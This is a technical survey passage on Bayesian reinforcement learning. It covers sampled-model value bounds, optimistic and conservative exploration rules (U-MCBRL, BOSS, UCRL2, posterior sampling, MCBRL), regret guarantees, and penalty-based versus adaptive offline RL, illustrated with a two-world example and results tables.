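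A second gap in the proof is that the greedy algorithm may not find the policy with the highest sample average. The union bound still covers whatever policy it finds, so subtracting ε from that policy's average gives a valid lower bound with the chosen confidence.

*Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) applies the union bound to policies that depend on the full history. With two states, two actions, two possible rewards and ten steps, such a policy must specify an action for each of about a billion histories. A memoryless policy must specify one for only 20 combinations of state and time step. The number of models the bound requires therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps for history-dependent policies, but only linearly for memoryless ones.

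Tamar and colleagues show that this exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, each model has its own binary code. The agent sees the digits one by one, with occasional errors, and then has to choose the right final action for that code. With ten digits there are 1,024 models. If they are equally likely, a sample of 1,024 draws misses about 37% of them, and the optimised policy has no basis for its final choice in a model missing from the sample. To address this, they penalise policies for committing fully to one action, which makes the result less sensitive to any single sampled model.

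### Why the estimate needs fresh samples

The estimate is also biased upwards if the planner optimises a policy on a set of models and then reports the policy's average value over the same models. In the two-world example at p = 0.3, suppose the planner draws just one model. With probability 0.3 it draws the good world, chooses to always take the risky action, and reports a value of 10. Otherwise it draws the bad world, chooses to play safe, and reports 5. The expected estimate is 6.5, although no memoryless policy is worth more than 5.

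With two models, the planner's estimate is 10 only if both are good worlds, which has probability 0.09. If it draws one of each, both policies average 5, and we can assume it chooses the safe one. The expected estimate is 0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 5 = 5.45.

| Models drawn | Expected estimate | Expected true value of the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 5.45 | 4.82 |
| 10 | 5.06 | 4.91 |

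A sample with too many good worlds makes the risky action look better than it is, and the planner then chooses it. This is why the estimates are too high and the true values are below 5.

The bias follows from the same swap of maximum and average as the full-information bound. Let V̂(π) be the average value of policy π over the sampled models. Then

E[ max over π of V̂(π) ] ≥ max over π of E[ V̂(π) ] = max over π of V(π, ξ),

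where each maximum is over memoryless policies. With one sampled model, the left side is the average of each model's own optimal value. The intended lower bound is then, on average, exactly the full-information upper bound. More samples bring it down towards the value of the best memoryless policy.

Fresh samples remove the bias. The planner first chooses a policy using one set of models, then draws a new set and averages the policy's value over that. The policy is now fixed before the new models are drawn, so the expected estimate equals its true value and Hoeffding's inequality applies without a union bound. Since only overestimates can invalidate a lower bound, the planner needs

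n ≥ c² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

fresh models. For returns up to 10, an error of 1 and 95% confidence, this is 150, whatever the number of states. The planner then subtracts 1 from the average and reports the result as its lower bound.

If the planner draws a single good world in the two-world example and chooses the policy of always taking the risky action, that policy's average over 150 fresh models will probably be close to its true value of 3. Su and Petrik's separate test models serve the same purpose. The planner doesn't need a second set for the mean-model policy if it calculates the mean directly from the belief, because the policy doesn't depend on the sampled models.

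Choosing between several policies on the fresh models brings back some of the bias, but a union bound over a short list can account for this with only modestly more models. For three candidates, such as the mean-model, greedy and reweighted policies, 205 fresh models are enough to keep all three overestimates below 1 with 95% confidence. The planner can then report the highest of the three averages, minus 1.

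## Exploring with upper bounds

An agent can use upper bounds to choose actions directly, by taking the action with the highest bound. The usual argument for this optimism is that if the action is as good as its bound, the agent has chosen well, and if not, the agent learns something and the bound falls. The argument fails if trying the action doesn't change its bound, which can happen with the averaged bounds from sampled models.

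### U-MCBRL

Dearden and colleagues had already averaged action values over sampled models, but according to Dimitrakakis, nobody had acted directly on the resulting upper bound before the 2013 paper on Monte-Carlo utility estimates. The algorithm in that paper, U-MCBRL, works as follows:

1. Draw N models from the current belief.
2. Solve each one, which gives the optimal value Q∗(μ, s, a) of every action a in every state s.
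3. Average these values over the N models to get q(s, a).
4. In each state the agent reaches, take the action with the highest q(s, a). Update the belief after every step, but keep the same q.
5. After a set number of steps, return to step 1 with the new belief, and make the next interval longer.

The intervals grow linearly because solving N models takes a lot of computation. If the first interval lasts one step and each later interval is one step longer, the agent computes only about 45 policies in its first 1,000 steps.

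Dimitrakakis compared U-MCBRL with four other methods. MCBRL acts on the lower bound from multi-sample backwards induction. UCRL acts on the most favourable model that fits the data. BGBRL adjusts one table of values slightly for each model it draws, without solving any of the models. Q(λ) learns action values directly from experience and explores by choosing random actions.

The test problems were the five-state chain, a double loop of states, a river in which the agent must swim against the current to reach a large reward, and a car that must climb a hill, with its position and speed reduced to a 5 × 5 grid. Dimitrakakis tuned each method on each problem, using ten runs per setting, and then measured it over 1,000 new runs. The table shows the average total reward and, in brackets, the computing time in seconds.

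| Problem | Q(λ) | UCRL | BGBRL | MCBRL (lower bound) | U-MCBRL (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2,000 (3) | 3,548 (1,613) | 3,598 (48) | 3,616 (464) | 3,623 (1,560) |
| Double loop | 2,058 (5) | 3,841 (369) | 3,926 (96) | 3,950 (2,343) | 3,948 (5,135) |
| River | 5 (5) | 314 (240) | 602 (69) | 625 (1,187) | 628 (2,329) |
| Car | −9,957 (15) | −9,952 (1,908) | −9,882 (886) | −9,827 (35,733) | −9,810 (66,252) |

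U-MCBRL beat every method except MCBRL, which Dimitrakakis describes as usually tied with it. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap on the chain and the river. MCBRL was slightly better on the double loop and U-MCBRL on the car, by less than 0.2% each time. U-MCBRL took about two to three times as long as MCBRL. BGBRL came close to both in a small fraction of the time.

An optimistic rule and a conservative one score almost the same, which is odd. Dimitrakakis attributes this to their shared structure, since both become Thompson sampling when N is 1. The tuning never selected N = 1, which did significantly worse over the 1,000 runs than either method with more samples.

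### Why the average does not reward exploration

Dimitrakakis calls a policy based on upper bounds exploratory and one based on lower bounds conservative. A bandit is a simple setting for testing these policies because its actions never change the physical state.

Let r(μ, a) be the expected reward of action a in model μ. Whatever the agent does now, it faces the same choices at the next step, so the optimal action value in a known model is

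Q∗(μ, a) = r(μ, a) + γ V∗(μ).

Averaging over the belief gives the upper bound for each action:

U(a) = Σ ξ(μ) r(μ, a) + γ Σ ξ(μ) V∗(μ).

The second term, the discounted full-information bound, does not depend on a, so it is the same for every action. The action with the highest upper bound is therefore the one with the highest expected immediate reward, which an agent planning in the mean model would also choose. The proof still holds if the state changes, as long as the agent's actions do not affect how it changes.

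In the two-world example at p = 0.3, the shared term is 5.85, so the bounds of 6.35 for the safe action and 6.15 for the risky one differ only by the immediate rewards, 0.5 and 0.3. The agent takes the safe action, learns nothing, and faces the same comparison at the next step. It therefore plays safe forever and earns 5, while the Bayes-optimal agent earns 6.15. The rule leads to this mistake at every p between 1/11 and 1/2, and just below 1/2 the agent earns 2.25 less than the Bayes-optimal agent.

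The upper bound's optimism does not encourage exploration. The bound assumes that the agent will know the true model from the next step on, whichever action it takes now, so the agent has no reason to choose an action for the information it provides. In a bandit, U-MCBRL therefore takes the action with the highest average reward. The best memoryless policy also always takes that action, so MCBRL, which uses the lower bound, behaves identically when given the same sampled models.

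When actions do change the state, the second term can differ between them, but this still does not make the agent seek information. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* warns that information-gathering actions always look suboptimal under the QMDP bound, which is the same average.

*Bayes-CPACE* (Lee, Choudhury and colleagues, 2018) tested a QMDP agent in a room where a tiger waits in one of two corners. Entering the tiger's corner gives a reward of −100, and entering the other gives 10. The agent can learn which corner holds the tiger only by first walking to the opposite wall. QMDP scored 0, while two planners that take account of learning scored 29. In the earlier Tiger problem, which has two doors and a penalty of 1 for listening, QMDP scored 16.5 and the best planner 18.0. QMDP did well there because it assumes it will learn the tiger's location whatever it does, and listening is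 the action with the smallest penalty while it waits.

The rule can also lead to too much exploration. Suppose an agent can either collect a guaranteed reward of 0.5 per step outside a room or enter the room and never leave. The room contains the earlier problem with 100 actions, of which only one gives a reward. Entering takes one step without reward. The averaged bound is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for entering and 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6 for staying outside one more step, so the agent enters. It then has to search for the right action and collects about 0.9 on average, whereas staying outside forever would have given it 5.

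### How sampling noise restores exploration

When the agent samples only a few models, the averages are noisy, and the noise sometimes makes the risky action look better. In the two-world example, the shared term cancels even in a sample, so the agent takes the risky action exactly when more than half of the N models are good worlds.

Suppose the agent draws new models at every step and has a probability x of trying the risky action each time. Its expected value V satisfies

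V = 6.15x + (1 − x)(0.5 + 0.9V).

If it tries, it learns which world it is in and gets 6.15 on average. Otherwise, it collects 0.5 and faces the same situation one step later.

| Models drawn per step | Chance of trying the risky action | Expected value at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Thompson sampling) | 30% | 5.93 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 5.84 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 5.76 |
| 11 | 7.8% | 5.53 |
| 100 | below 0.04% | 5.00 |

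A more accurate estimate of the bound makes the agent worse here. Thompson sampling does best because its single draw gives the noisiest estimate. It tries each action with exactly the probability that it is the right one for the true model, so it cannot get stuck. At p = 0.3 it needs about three draws on average before it tries the risky action. The remaining loss of 0.22 comes from that delay.

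This reverses the result of the 2013 experiment, in which one sample did worse than several. One difference is that in the two-world example, a single try of the risky action reveals which world the agent is in. On a problem like the chain, the agent learns gradually, and a model drawn at random can be poor in many states at once. The growing intervals between draws also make a bad draw more harmful. If the two-world agent redraws at intervals of 1, 2, 3, ... steps, the value of Thompson sampling falls from 5.93 to about 5.58. A draw of the bad world then makes the agent play safe for longer, and an agent that tries the risky action and gets nothing keeps repeating it until the next draw.

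The experiment therefore does not show that the upper bound itself causes exploration. U-MCBRL may have explored because its samples were noisy, or because the averaged values drew it towards states that are valuable in some of the models.

### Optimism about the best model

Other optimistic methods act on the most favourable plausible model instead of the average. This works in the two-world example because the risky action's value under that model is 10 until the agent tries it. If the action fails, the agent rules out the good world and the value drops.

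In *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2012) do this with sampled models. Their algorithm, BOSS ("best of sampled set"), draws K models and merges them into one, in which the agent chooses both an action and the sampled model that determines its outcome. With four actions and five models, each state has 20 options. The solution can use different models in different states, so the merged model is at least as favourable as the best of the K. The agent follows this solution until it has taken some action in some state B times, then draws new models.

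To be optimistic, BOSS needs at least one sampled model whose value is at least as high as the true model's. Let P be the probability that a single draw achieves this. If P is at least δ/2, all K draws miss with probability at most (1 − δ/2)ᴷ, which is no more than δ/2 when K is large enough. If P is smaller than δ/2, the true model is among the most favourable δ/2 of the belief, which happens with probability at most δ/2 if the belief is correct. The total chance of failure is then at most δ. For δ = 0.05, 146 models are enough for one state and one round of sampling.

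Asmuth and colleagues used far fewer in practice, with K = 5 and B = 10. On the chain with two unknown parameters, BOSS scored 3,651, as good as BEETLE and well above the mean-model agent's 3,257. With 40 unknown parameters, it scored 3,003, slightly below the mean-model agent (3,078) and a form of Thompson sampling (3,158).

BOSS's performance depends heavily on its settings. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* describes it as robust but prone to over-exploration, and sensitive to the parameter that decides when it resamples. In the two-world example with B = 10, a BOSS agent that has drawn a good world takes the risky action ten times before it draws again, even if the first try fails. At p = 0.3 this is worth 3 + 0.7 × 0.9¹⁰ × 5, or about 4.22, which is less than always playing safe. With B = 1 it resamples after the first try and gets the full 6.15.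 The number of models also matters. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a later version by Castro and Precup that reduced computing time and increased reward by drawing more models when the belief is more spread out.

UCRL does not use a prior. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents an improved version, UCRL2, which puts a confidence interval around each estimated reward and each set of transition probabilities. It finds the model within these intervals that has the highest achievable reward, and follows the best policy for that model. It computes a new policy when the number of times the agent has taken some action in some state has doubled since the last update.

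Before it has any data, such a method treats the good world as plausible whatever p is, so it always tries the risky action. This is right at p = 0.3 but wrong at p = 0.05, where trying is worth 4.5 + 5.5 × 0.05 = 4.775 and playing safe is worth 5.

| Rule | Value at p = 0.05 | Value at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged upper bounds, many samples | 5 | 5 |
| Thompson sampling, redrawn each step | 4.92 | 5.93 |
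| Most favourable plausible model | 4.775 | 6.15 |
| Bayes-optimal | 5 | 6.15 |

BOSS falls between the last two kinds of optimism because it can act on the good world only if that world is among the models it samples. With five samples, this happens 83% of the time at p = 0.3 and 23% of the time at p = 0.05.

The value lost to over-exploration depends on how patient the agent is. Trying the risky action is worthwhile when p exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). This threshold is 1/11 at γ = 0.9 and 1/101 at γ = 0.99, so at p = 0.05 only the more patient agent should take the risk. Optimism about the best model is a good approximation when the future is long and one bad try loses little by comparison.

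### Bonuses for untried actions

A cheaper form of optimism is to plan in the mean model and add a bonus to the reward of actions the agent has rarely tried. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use a bonus of

β / (1 + n),

where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in that state, including the imaginary observations that make up the prior. The agent plans as if its belief, and hence the bonus, will never change, so it only has to solve an ordinary MDP.

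With rewards between 0 and 1 and a planning horizon of H steps, they prove that β = 2H² is large enough to make the planned value an upper bound on the Bayes-optimal value. The reason is that one more observation changes the estimated transition probabilities by at most 2/(1 + n) in total, which limits how much the agent can gain by learning. As n grows, the bonus disappears and the bound tightens. With high probability, the agent is within ε of Bayes-optimal on all but a number of steps proportional to

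S·A·H⁶/ε² × log(S·A/δ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

In the two-world example, a bonus b makes the agent try the risky action when p + b exceeds 0.5. A bonus of 0.3 gives the right choice at p = 0.3 and at p = 0.05, and a bonus of about 0.41 gives the right choice at every p, but finding that number requires the exact solution. The theorem's β for ten steps is 200, which would make the agent try the risky action at any p. Kolter and Ng also found that the theoretical β was much too large. On the chain with H = 6, the theoretical β is 72, while the best setting they found was 2.5.

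*Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) objects that this method is optimistic about the rewards, although in Kolter and Ng's setting the agent already knows the rewards and is uncertain about the transitions. BOSS is instead optimistic about the transitions.

Many exploration methods come with a PAC-MDP guarantee ("probably approximately correct"), which means that, with high probability, the agent is close to the best policy for the true model on all but a limited number of steps. Kolter and Ng prove in their second theorem that no method can have this guarantee if it fixes the scale of its bonus in advance and the bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, which the agent doesn't know, and another gives a known reward slightly below the first action's average. With a probability of at least 15%, the agent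 has such bad luck with the first action that it switches to the second, learns nothing more, and never goes back.

The Bayes-optimal policy does not have the guarantee either. It gives up on an action when further trials would lower the expected total reward, as the two-world agent does at p = 0.05. A method that always eventually finds the best policy must therefore explore more than is optimal under the belief.

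Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, aim for the stronger guarantee with a different kind of bonus. They argue that adding a bonus to an estimated reward is misleading when the estimate itself is unreliable. EUBRL replaces part of the estimate instead:

(1 − w) × estimated reward + w × E.

E measures the agent's uncertainty about the action in that state, and w is E divided by its largest possible value. The estimate has no weight for an action the agent knows nothing about, but gets nearly all the weight as the agent gathers data and w falls towards zero. In the versions with guarantees, E shrinks like 1/√n, so the added term w × E shrinks like 1/n. Kolter and Ng's second theorem rules out guarantees for a term that shrinks this fast only when its scale is fixed, and Ma and Lee's guarantees depend on choosing the scale of E to suit the problem and the allowed chance of failure.

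Ma and Lee prove that over T steps, the total regret of EUBRL grows like

√(S·A·T) / (1 − γ)^1.5,

plus a term that does not grow with T except through logarithms. No algorithm can have a better rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee reaches this rate once T exceeds about S³A/(1 − γ), which is 320,000 steps for 20 states, four actions and γ = 0.9. They also prove a nearly optimal limit on the number of steps that are worse than ε below the optimum. They believe this is the first such result for discounted problems in which the agent has to learn by acting and cannot sample any state and action it likes.

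### New guarantees for Thompson sampling

In an MDP, Thompson sampling is usually called posterior sampling, and the agent draws one model per episode. Posterior sampling adds no bonus and does not search for the most favourable model, so it is less obvious why it should explore enough.

The standard proof rests on one observation. Given everything the agent has seen, the true model and the sampled model have the same probability distribution. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, and the expected regret of an episode becomes

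E[ V(π, sampled model) − V(π, true model) ],

where π is the policy the agent follows. The unknown optimal policy has dropped out. The agent loses reward only to the extent that the sampled model misjudges the policy it is actually following, and following that policy produces the data that corrects the error.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, use this to settle a question that earlier papers had left as a conjecture. Over K episodes of H steps, they show that the average regret of unmodified posterior sampling grows like

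√(S·A·H³·K),

up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term. This is the best possible rate for models whose rules may differ between the steps of an episode, and it holds for every prior. The sharpest earlier results needed assumptions about the prior, for example that learning about one action says nothing about another. That assumption often fails. In the chain with one unknown parameter, every observation is informative about all states.

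The analysis was difficult because the values are computed from the sampled transition probabilities, so their errors are related. Guarding against every possible combination adds a factor of √S. Goo and Hong compare both the sampled model and the true one with the observed transition frequencies. This confines the factor to one term, which they show is small. The result assumes that the agent can draw exactly from its belief and solve each model exactly.

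If K is 100 times larger, the limit on total regret is ten times higher, so the limit per episode is ten times lower. These limits apply to regret averaged over the prior, however. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that some individual models may still be hard for the algorithm, and lists variants that add optimism to posterior sampling to deal with them.

Low regret is also the wrong goal if the agent only needs to find the best policy and rewards along the way don't matter. Kone and Jamieson (2026), in *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, note that an algorithm with good regret cannot find the best policy as fast as possible in every model, because it spends too little time on actions that look poor. Their method finds the policy that looks best so far, then draws models from a widened belief until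 it draws one in which a different policy is better. The agent explores where that model differs from its current estimate. As the required confidence approaches certainty, the number of episodes approaches the theoretical minimum. In the two-world example, an agent with this goal would try the risky action immediately, whatever the value of p.

### Regret against an agent that already knows the model

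These guarantees compare the agent with the best policy for the true model. The average of that benchmark over the belief is the full-information bound, so part of the regret is unavoidable. In the two-world example at p = 0.3, Thompson sampling has a regret of 6.5 − 5.93 = 0.57, and a better policy could have earned only 0.22 of this. At p = 0.05, playing safe is Bayes-optimal and still has a regret of 0.25.

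Kleine Buening and colleagues call the whole shortfall Bayesian regret and the avoidable part Bayes-optimal regret. For a given prior, the two differ by the same amount for every policy, so they rank policies in the same order. But Bayesian regret can be large even when a policy can't be improved. In the problem with 100 actions, the best possible policy has a Bayesian regret of about 9 out of 10 and a Bayes-optimal regret of zero.

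The unavoidable part matters less over a long run. Without discounting, the best agent in the two-world example loses 0.35 in total at p = 0.3, however many steps follow. In a guarantee about how fast regret grows over millions of steps, this is negligible. But many of the guarantees say little about shorter runs. The limit that Jaksch and colleagues prove for UCRL2 is

34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)),

where the diameter D is the average number of steps the agent needs to get between the two states that are furthest apart. With five states, two actions, a diameter of 10 and 95% confidence, this limit exceeds T until about 125 million steps have passed. Since the agent cannot lose more than 1 per step, the guarantee is empty until then.

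Judging by the worst case also favours exploration that a particular belief would not support. In the two-world example, an agent that always tries the risky action once has a regret of 0 in the good world and 0.5 in the bad one. No policy has a worst-case regret below about 0.45, so this agent is nearly optimal by that standard. But if it has good reason to put p at 0.05, trying the risky action is a mistake.

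Regret can understate losses too. For discounted problems, Ma and Lee add up the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value in each state the agent visits. Jaksch and colleagues criticise this kind of measure because it follows the agent's own path and ignores the better states that another policy would have reached. If an agent falls into a trap where no policy can earn anything, its regret by this measure is zero at every later step. The guarantee for UCRL2 uses a stricter measure, which compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned by following its own path. But the guarantee requires a finite diameter, which means the agent can always get back from any state. Optimistic exploration is much more dangerous without that assumption, because an agent that tries every action that could plausibly be good will also try actions it cannot undo.

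## Acting on lower bounds: conservative policies

Instead of acting on the highest upper bound, an agent can follow the policy with the highest lower bound. MCBRL (Monte-Carlo Bayesian reinforcement learning), from Dimitrakakis's 2011 paper on tight lower bounds, does this in a loop:

1. Draw n models from the current belief.
2. Use backwards induction over these models to find a memoryless policy with a high average value.
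3. Follow that policy for B steps.
4. Update the belief and return to step 1.

With n = 1, this is Thompson sampling with a new draw every B steps.

The lower bound in step 2 assumes that the agent follows the same policy forever, but the agent replans every B steps. If it calculated values exactly, and changed its policy only when the new one was at least as good under the new belief, its expected return would be at least the planned value. MCBRL estimates values from samples and does not compare the new policy with the old one, so this guarantee holds only approximately.

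### What "conservative" means

A policy is conservative in this sense if it is planned without counting the value of future learning. A memoryless policy cannot react to what the agent finds out, so the planner values an informative action only for the rewards and states it leads to. In the two-world example, always playing safe is worth 5 and always taking the risky action is worth 10p. The table shows the results when the agent averages over the exact belief instead of a sample and replans after every step.

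| Belief p | Planned policy | Planned value | Value with replanning | Bayes-optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always safe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | Always safe | 5 | 5 | 6.15 |
| 0.6 | Always risky | 6 | 7.8 | 7.8 |

At p = 0.3, the agent never tries the risky action. The safe action gives it no information, so it makes the same plan every time. At p = 0.6, it plans to take the risky action forever, but if the first try gives no reward, it learns that the world is bad and switches to the safe action. It therefore does as well as the Bayes-optimal agent, although it ignored the value of learning when it planned. If it replans only every ten steps, it repeats a failed action nine more times, and its value falls to about 6.70.

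MCBRL is conservative in this sense but not risk-averse, because it optimizes only the average over plausible models. The plan at p = 0.6 earns 10 in the good world and nothing in the bad one, which has a probability of 40%. An agent that optimized for the worst plausible model would choose the safe option instead.

### The chain experiment

Dimitrakakis tested MCBRL on the five-state chain, where actions sometimes have the opposite effect, and compared it with an agent that solves the mean model again at every step. Each method had 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95. MCBRL used 1, 8 or 16 models.

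| Method | Average total reward | Average discounted return | Range of the middle 80% of runs (total reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean model | 3,287 | 26.64 | 2,518 to 3,842 |
| MCBRL, 1 model | 3,166 | 28.50 | 2,748 to 3,582 |
| MCBRL, 8 models | 3,358 | 29.65 | 2,932 to 3,800 |
| MCBRL, 16 models | 3,376 | 29.95 | 2,946 to 3,830 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the average total rewards do not overlap. The average is 3,677 for an agent that knows the model, so using 16 models closes about 23% of the gap between the mean-model agent and this ideal.

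Almost all of the improvement comes from the worst runs. The 90th-percentile score is about the same for the mean-model agent and for MCBRL with 16 models, but the 10th-percentile score is 2,518 for the mean-model agent and 2,946 for MCBRL. The mean-model agent is likely to get stuck in a poor routine, whereas MCBRL with several models got stuck in fewer than 1% of runs.

The prior may make it easier for the agent to get stuck. It gives each of the five possible next states a weight of 1/5, so a single observation raises the estimated probability of the observed state from 0.2 to 0.6. If a good action slips the first time, the agent can conclude that it is bad and stop taking it. The action's effects still vary across sampled models, and in some of them it remains worthwhile.

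With one model, MCBRL has a lower total reward than the mean-model agent but a higher discounted return. At a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after the first 60 steps carry less than 5% of the total weight, so the one-model agent did better early on and worse later. Dimitrakakis finds that MCBRL explores far too much with one model and explores less as the number of models grows. More models also reduce exploration in the two-world example, but there the agent does worse as a result.

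The paper also lists a score of 1,754 for BEETLE, which plans with sampled future beliefs. This score comes from a different experiment, in the 2006 paper by Poupart and colleagues. BEETLE's agent knew the rewards and had to learn 40 transition parameters, while MCBRL's agent also had to learn the rewards. The priors may also have differed in strength. The mean-model agent scored 3,078 in the BEETLE paper and 3,287 here, so the set-up can shift scores by about 200 points. That is too little to explain a gap of 1,600, so MCBRL is probably much better when the agent starts with little knowledge. But the comparison leaves out the versions of BEETLE with only one or two unknown parameters, which scored about 3,650.

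### Learning from a fixed dataset

When an agent overvalues an action, taking that action usually reveals the error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot try actions and has to produce a policy from a fixed set of states, actions and rewards recorded under another policy. Offline learning is useful in fields such as robotics, where trial and error can be dangerous or expensive.

Many offline methods train an ensemble of neural networks, each starting from different random weights, to predict the next state and reward. The ensemble serves as a rough sample from the belief. The planner then improves a policy in rollouts, which are simulations that use these models.

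The models usually agree where there is plenty of data, but elsewhere they can be badly wrong. A planner that maximises predicted return will favour actions whose value the models overestimate. Evaluating the policy on fresh samples does not remove this bias if every model in the ensemble has the same error.

### Penalties for disagreement

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where the models disagree:

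r̂(s, a) − λ·u(s, a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u measures the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trace this approach to two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL. MOPO subtracts a mild penalty based on how noisy its models expect the outcome to be, and typically simulates only one to five steps at a time. MOReL ends the simulation with a large penalty as soon as the disagreement exceeds a threshold. It can simulate up to 500 steps, because it never relies on values from regions where the models disagree.

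A penalty gives a true lower bound if it is always at least as large as the model's error. Let V be the value of a policy in the real environment, with rewards r and transition probabilities P, and let P̂ be the learned transition probabilities. The learned model overstates the value of taking action a once by

e(s, a) = [ r̂(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ] − [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

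At each state, the penalised value minus the real value is e − λu for the policy's action, plus γ times the average of the same difference at the next state. Unrolling this gives a discounted sum of the terms e − λu. If no term is positive, the penalised value cannot exceed the real one.

This guarantee is stronger than the earlier lower bounds, which hold only on average over the belief. But the planner has no access to e and can measure only how much its models disagree. Models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly say that penalties "ideally" achieve the lower bound.

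In the two-world example, suppose a fraction p of the models predict a reward of 1 for the risky action and the rest predict 0. Their average prediction is p and their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With λ = 1, an agent that plans with the penalised average takes the risky action only if p is above about 0.85. A memoryless agent without a penalty takes it when p is above 0.5, and the Bayes-optimal agent tries it when p is above 0.09.

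The penalised value is still not always a lower bound. At p = 0.9, the penalised reward is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the agent expects a return of 6 from always taking the risky action, but in the bad world it gets nothing. The bound holds in the bad world only if λ is at least √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.65 at p = 0.3 and 3 at p = 0.9. The required λ grows as more of the models predict the wrong reward. A penalty of this size cuts the estimated reward to 0, so an agent that required a valid bound in both worlds would never take the risky action.

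### Adapting instead of penalising

A penalty treats uncertainty as fixed, but a policy that reacts to what it observes can reduce the uncertainty after deployment. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), by Ghosh and colleagues, argues that a limited dataset makes the agent's problem partially observable. Several models fit the data and the agent cannot observe which one is true, so the best policy adapts as evidence comes in. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that when an agent will keep interacting with its environment, offline learning should give it a policy that can still improve.

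Ni and colleagues illustrate the argument with a bandit much like the two-world example. The dataset contains pulls of only one arm, which gives a reward half the time. Their models' predictions differ about ten times as much for the other arm, so an agent with a strong enough penalty never pulls it. An agent with a memory and no penalty tries the unseen arm briefly and then sticks with the better one. It does slightly worse than the penalised agent if the unseen arm is bad and much better if it is good.

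For larger problems, they developed an algorithm called NEUBAY, which draws one of 100 models for each rollout and trains a neural network with memory to do well on average. Keeping the same model for the whole rollout is important because if the simulator drew a new model at every step and the agent's belief never changed, the agent would be planning in the mean model. In the earlier waiting example, where the agent either moves to a rewarding state at once or never does, that would raise the estimated value from the correct 4.5 to about 8.2.

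Rollouts also have to be long. A short rollout ends with an estimate of all future reward, and most of the overvaluation comes from this estimate. At γ = 0.99, the estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256. NEUBAY continues each rollout until the models' disagreement exceeds its maximum over the dataset, which often takes hundreds of steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered this threshold to the 90th percentile, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

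They also tested NEUBAY with a penalty and without memory. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. The averages for Adroit (handling objects with a robotic arm) and AntMaze (finding a way through a maze) exclude datasets where the method failed completely.

| Benchmark | No penalty | Weak penalty (λ = 0.2) | Strong penalty (λ = 5) | No penalty, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
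| D4RL locomotion, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
| Adroit, 3 datasets | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze, 4 datasets | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

Strong penalties hurt performance on every benchmark. Memory was essential in AntMaze but made little difference in locomotion, and on NeoRL the agent without memory did slightly better. So most of NEUBAY's success in locomotion does not come from adapting after deployment, although such adaptation was the main argument for dropping the penalty.

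Results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On data from a half-trained policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with low-quality data or moderately broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage. On D4RL locomotion, the best penalised method averaged 83.6.

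Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is common in such comparisons, but an agent with only the dataset could not do it. They also suggest bringing penalties back where safety matters.

### Belief updating, search and a penalty together

Chen and colleagues use both approaches. Their planner, BA-MCTS, starts with equal probabilities for 6 to 13 learned models and updates them by Bayes' rule as a trajectory unfolds. At each simulated step, it draws the outcome from the belief-weighted mixture of models and then updates the belief. Planning in the mean model omits this update. In the waiting example, one step without moving would rule out the model in which the agent moves at once, and the estimated value would be correct.

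Belief updating improved the overall accuracy of simulated rollouts on 10 of 12 datasets. On one Hopper dataset, the combined error for states and rewards fell from 201.5 to 37.6. It cannot help where every model is wrong, so Chen and colleagues keep a penalty as well:

λ × the standard deviation, over models i, of [ rᵢ + γ Q(s′ᵢ, a′) ],

where rᵢ and s′ᵢ are model i's predictions, a′ is the policy's next action and Q is the current value estimate. Disagreement costs the agent nothing unless it affects the value. If two models predict different positions for a robot but the same reward and future value, there is no penalty.

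At about a tenth of the simulated states, the planner also runs a tree search over future states and beliefs to find a better action. A neural network learns from the results, so the agent does not need to search after deployment. Chen and colleagues prove that the search converges to the optimal value of the penalised problem, apart from an error from the value estimates at the ends of the branches. The theorem does not establish that this value is below the real return.

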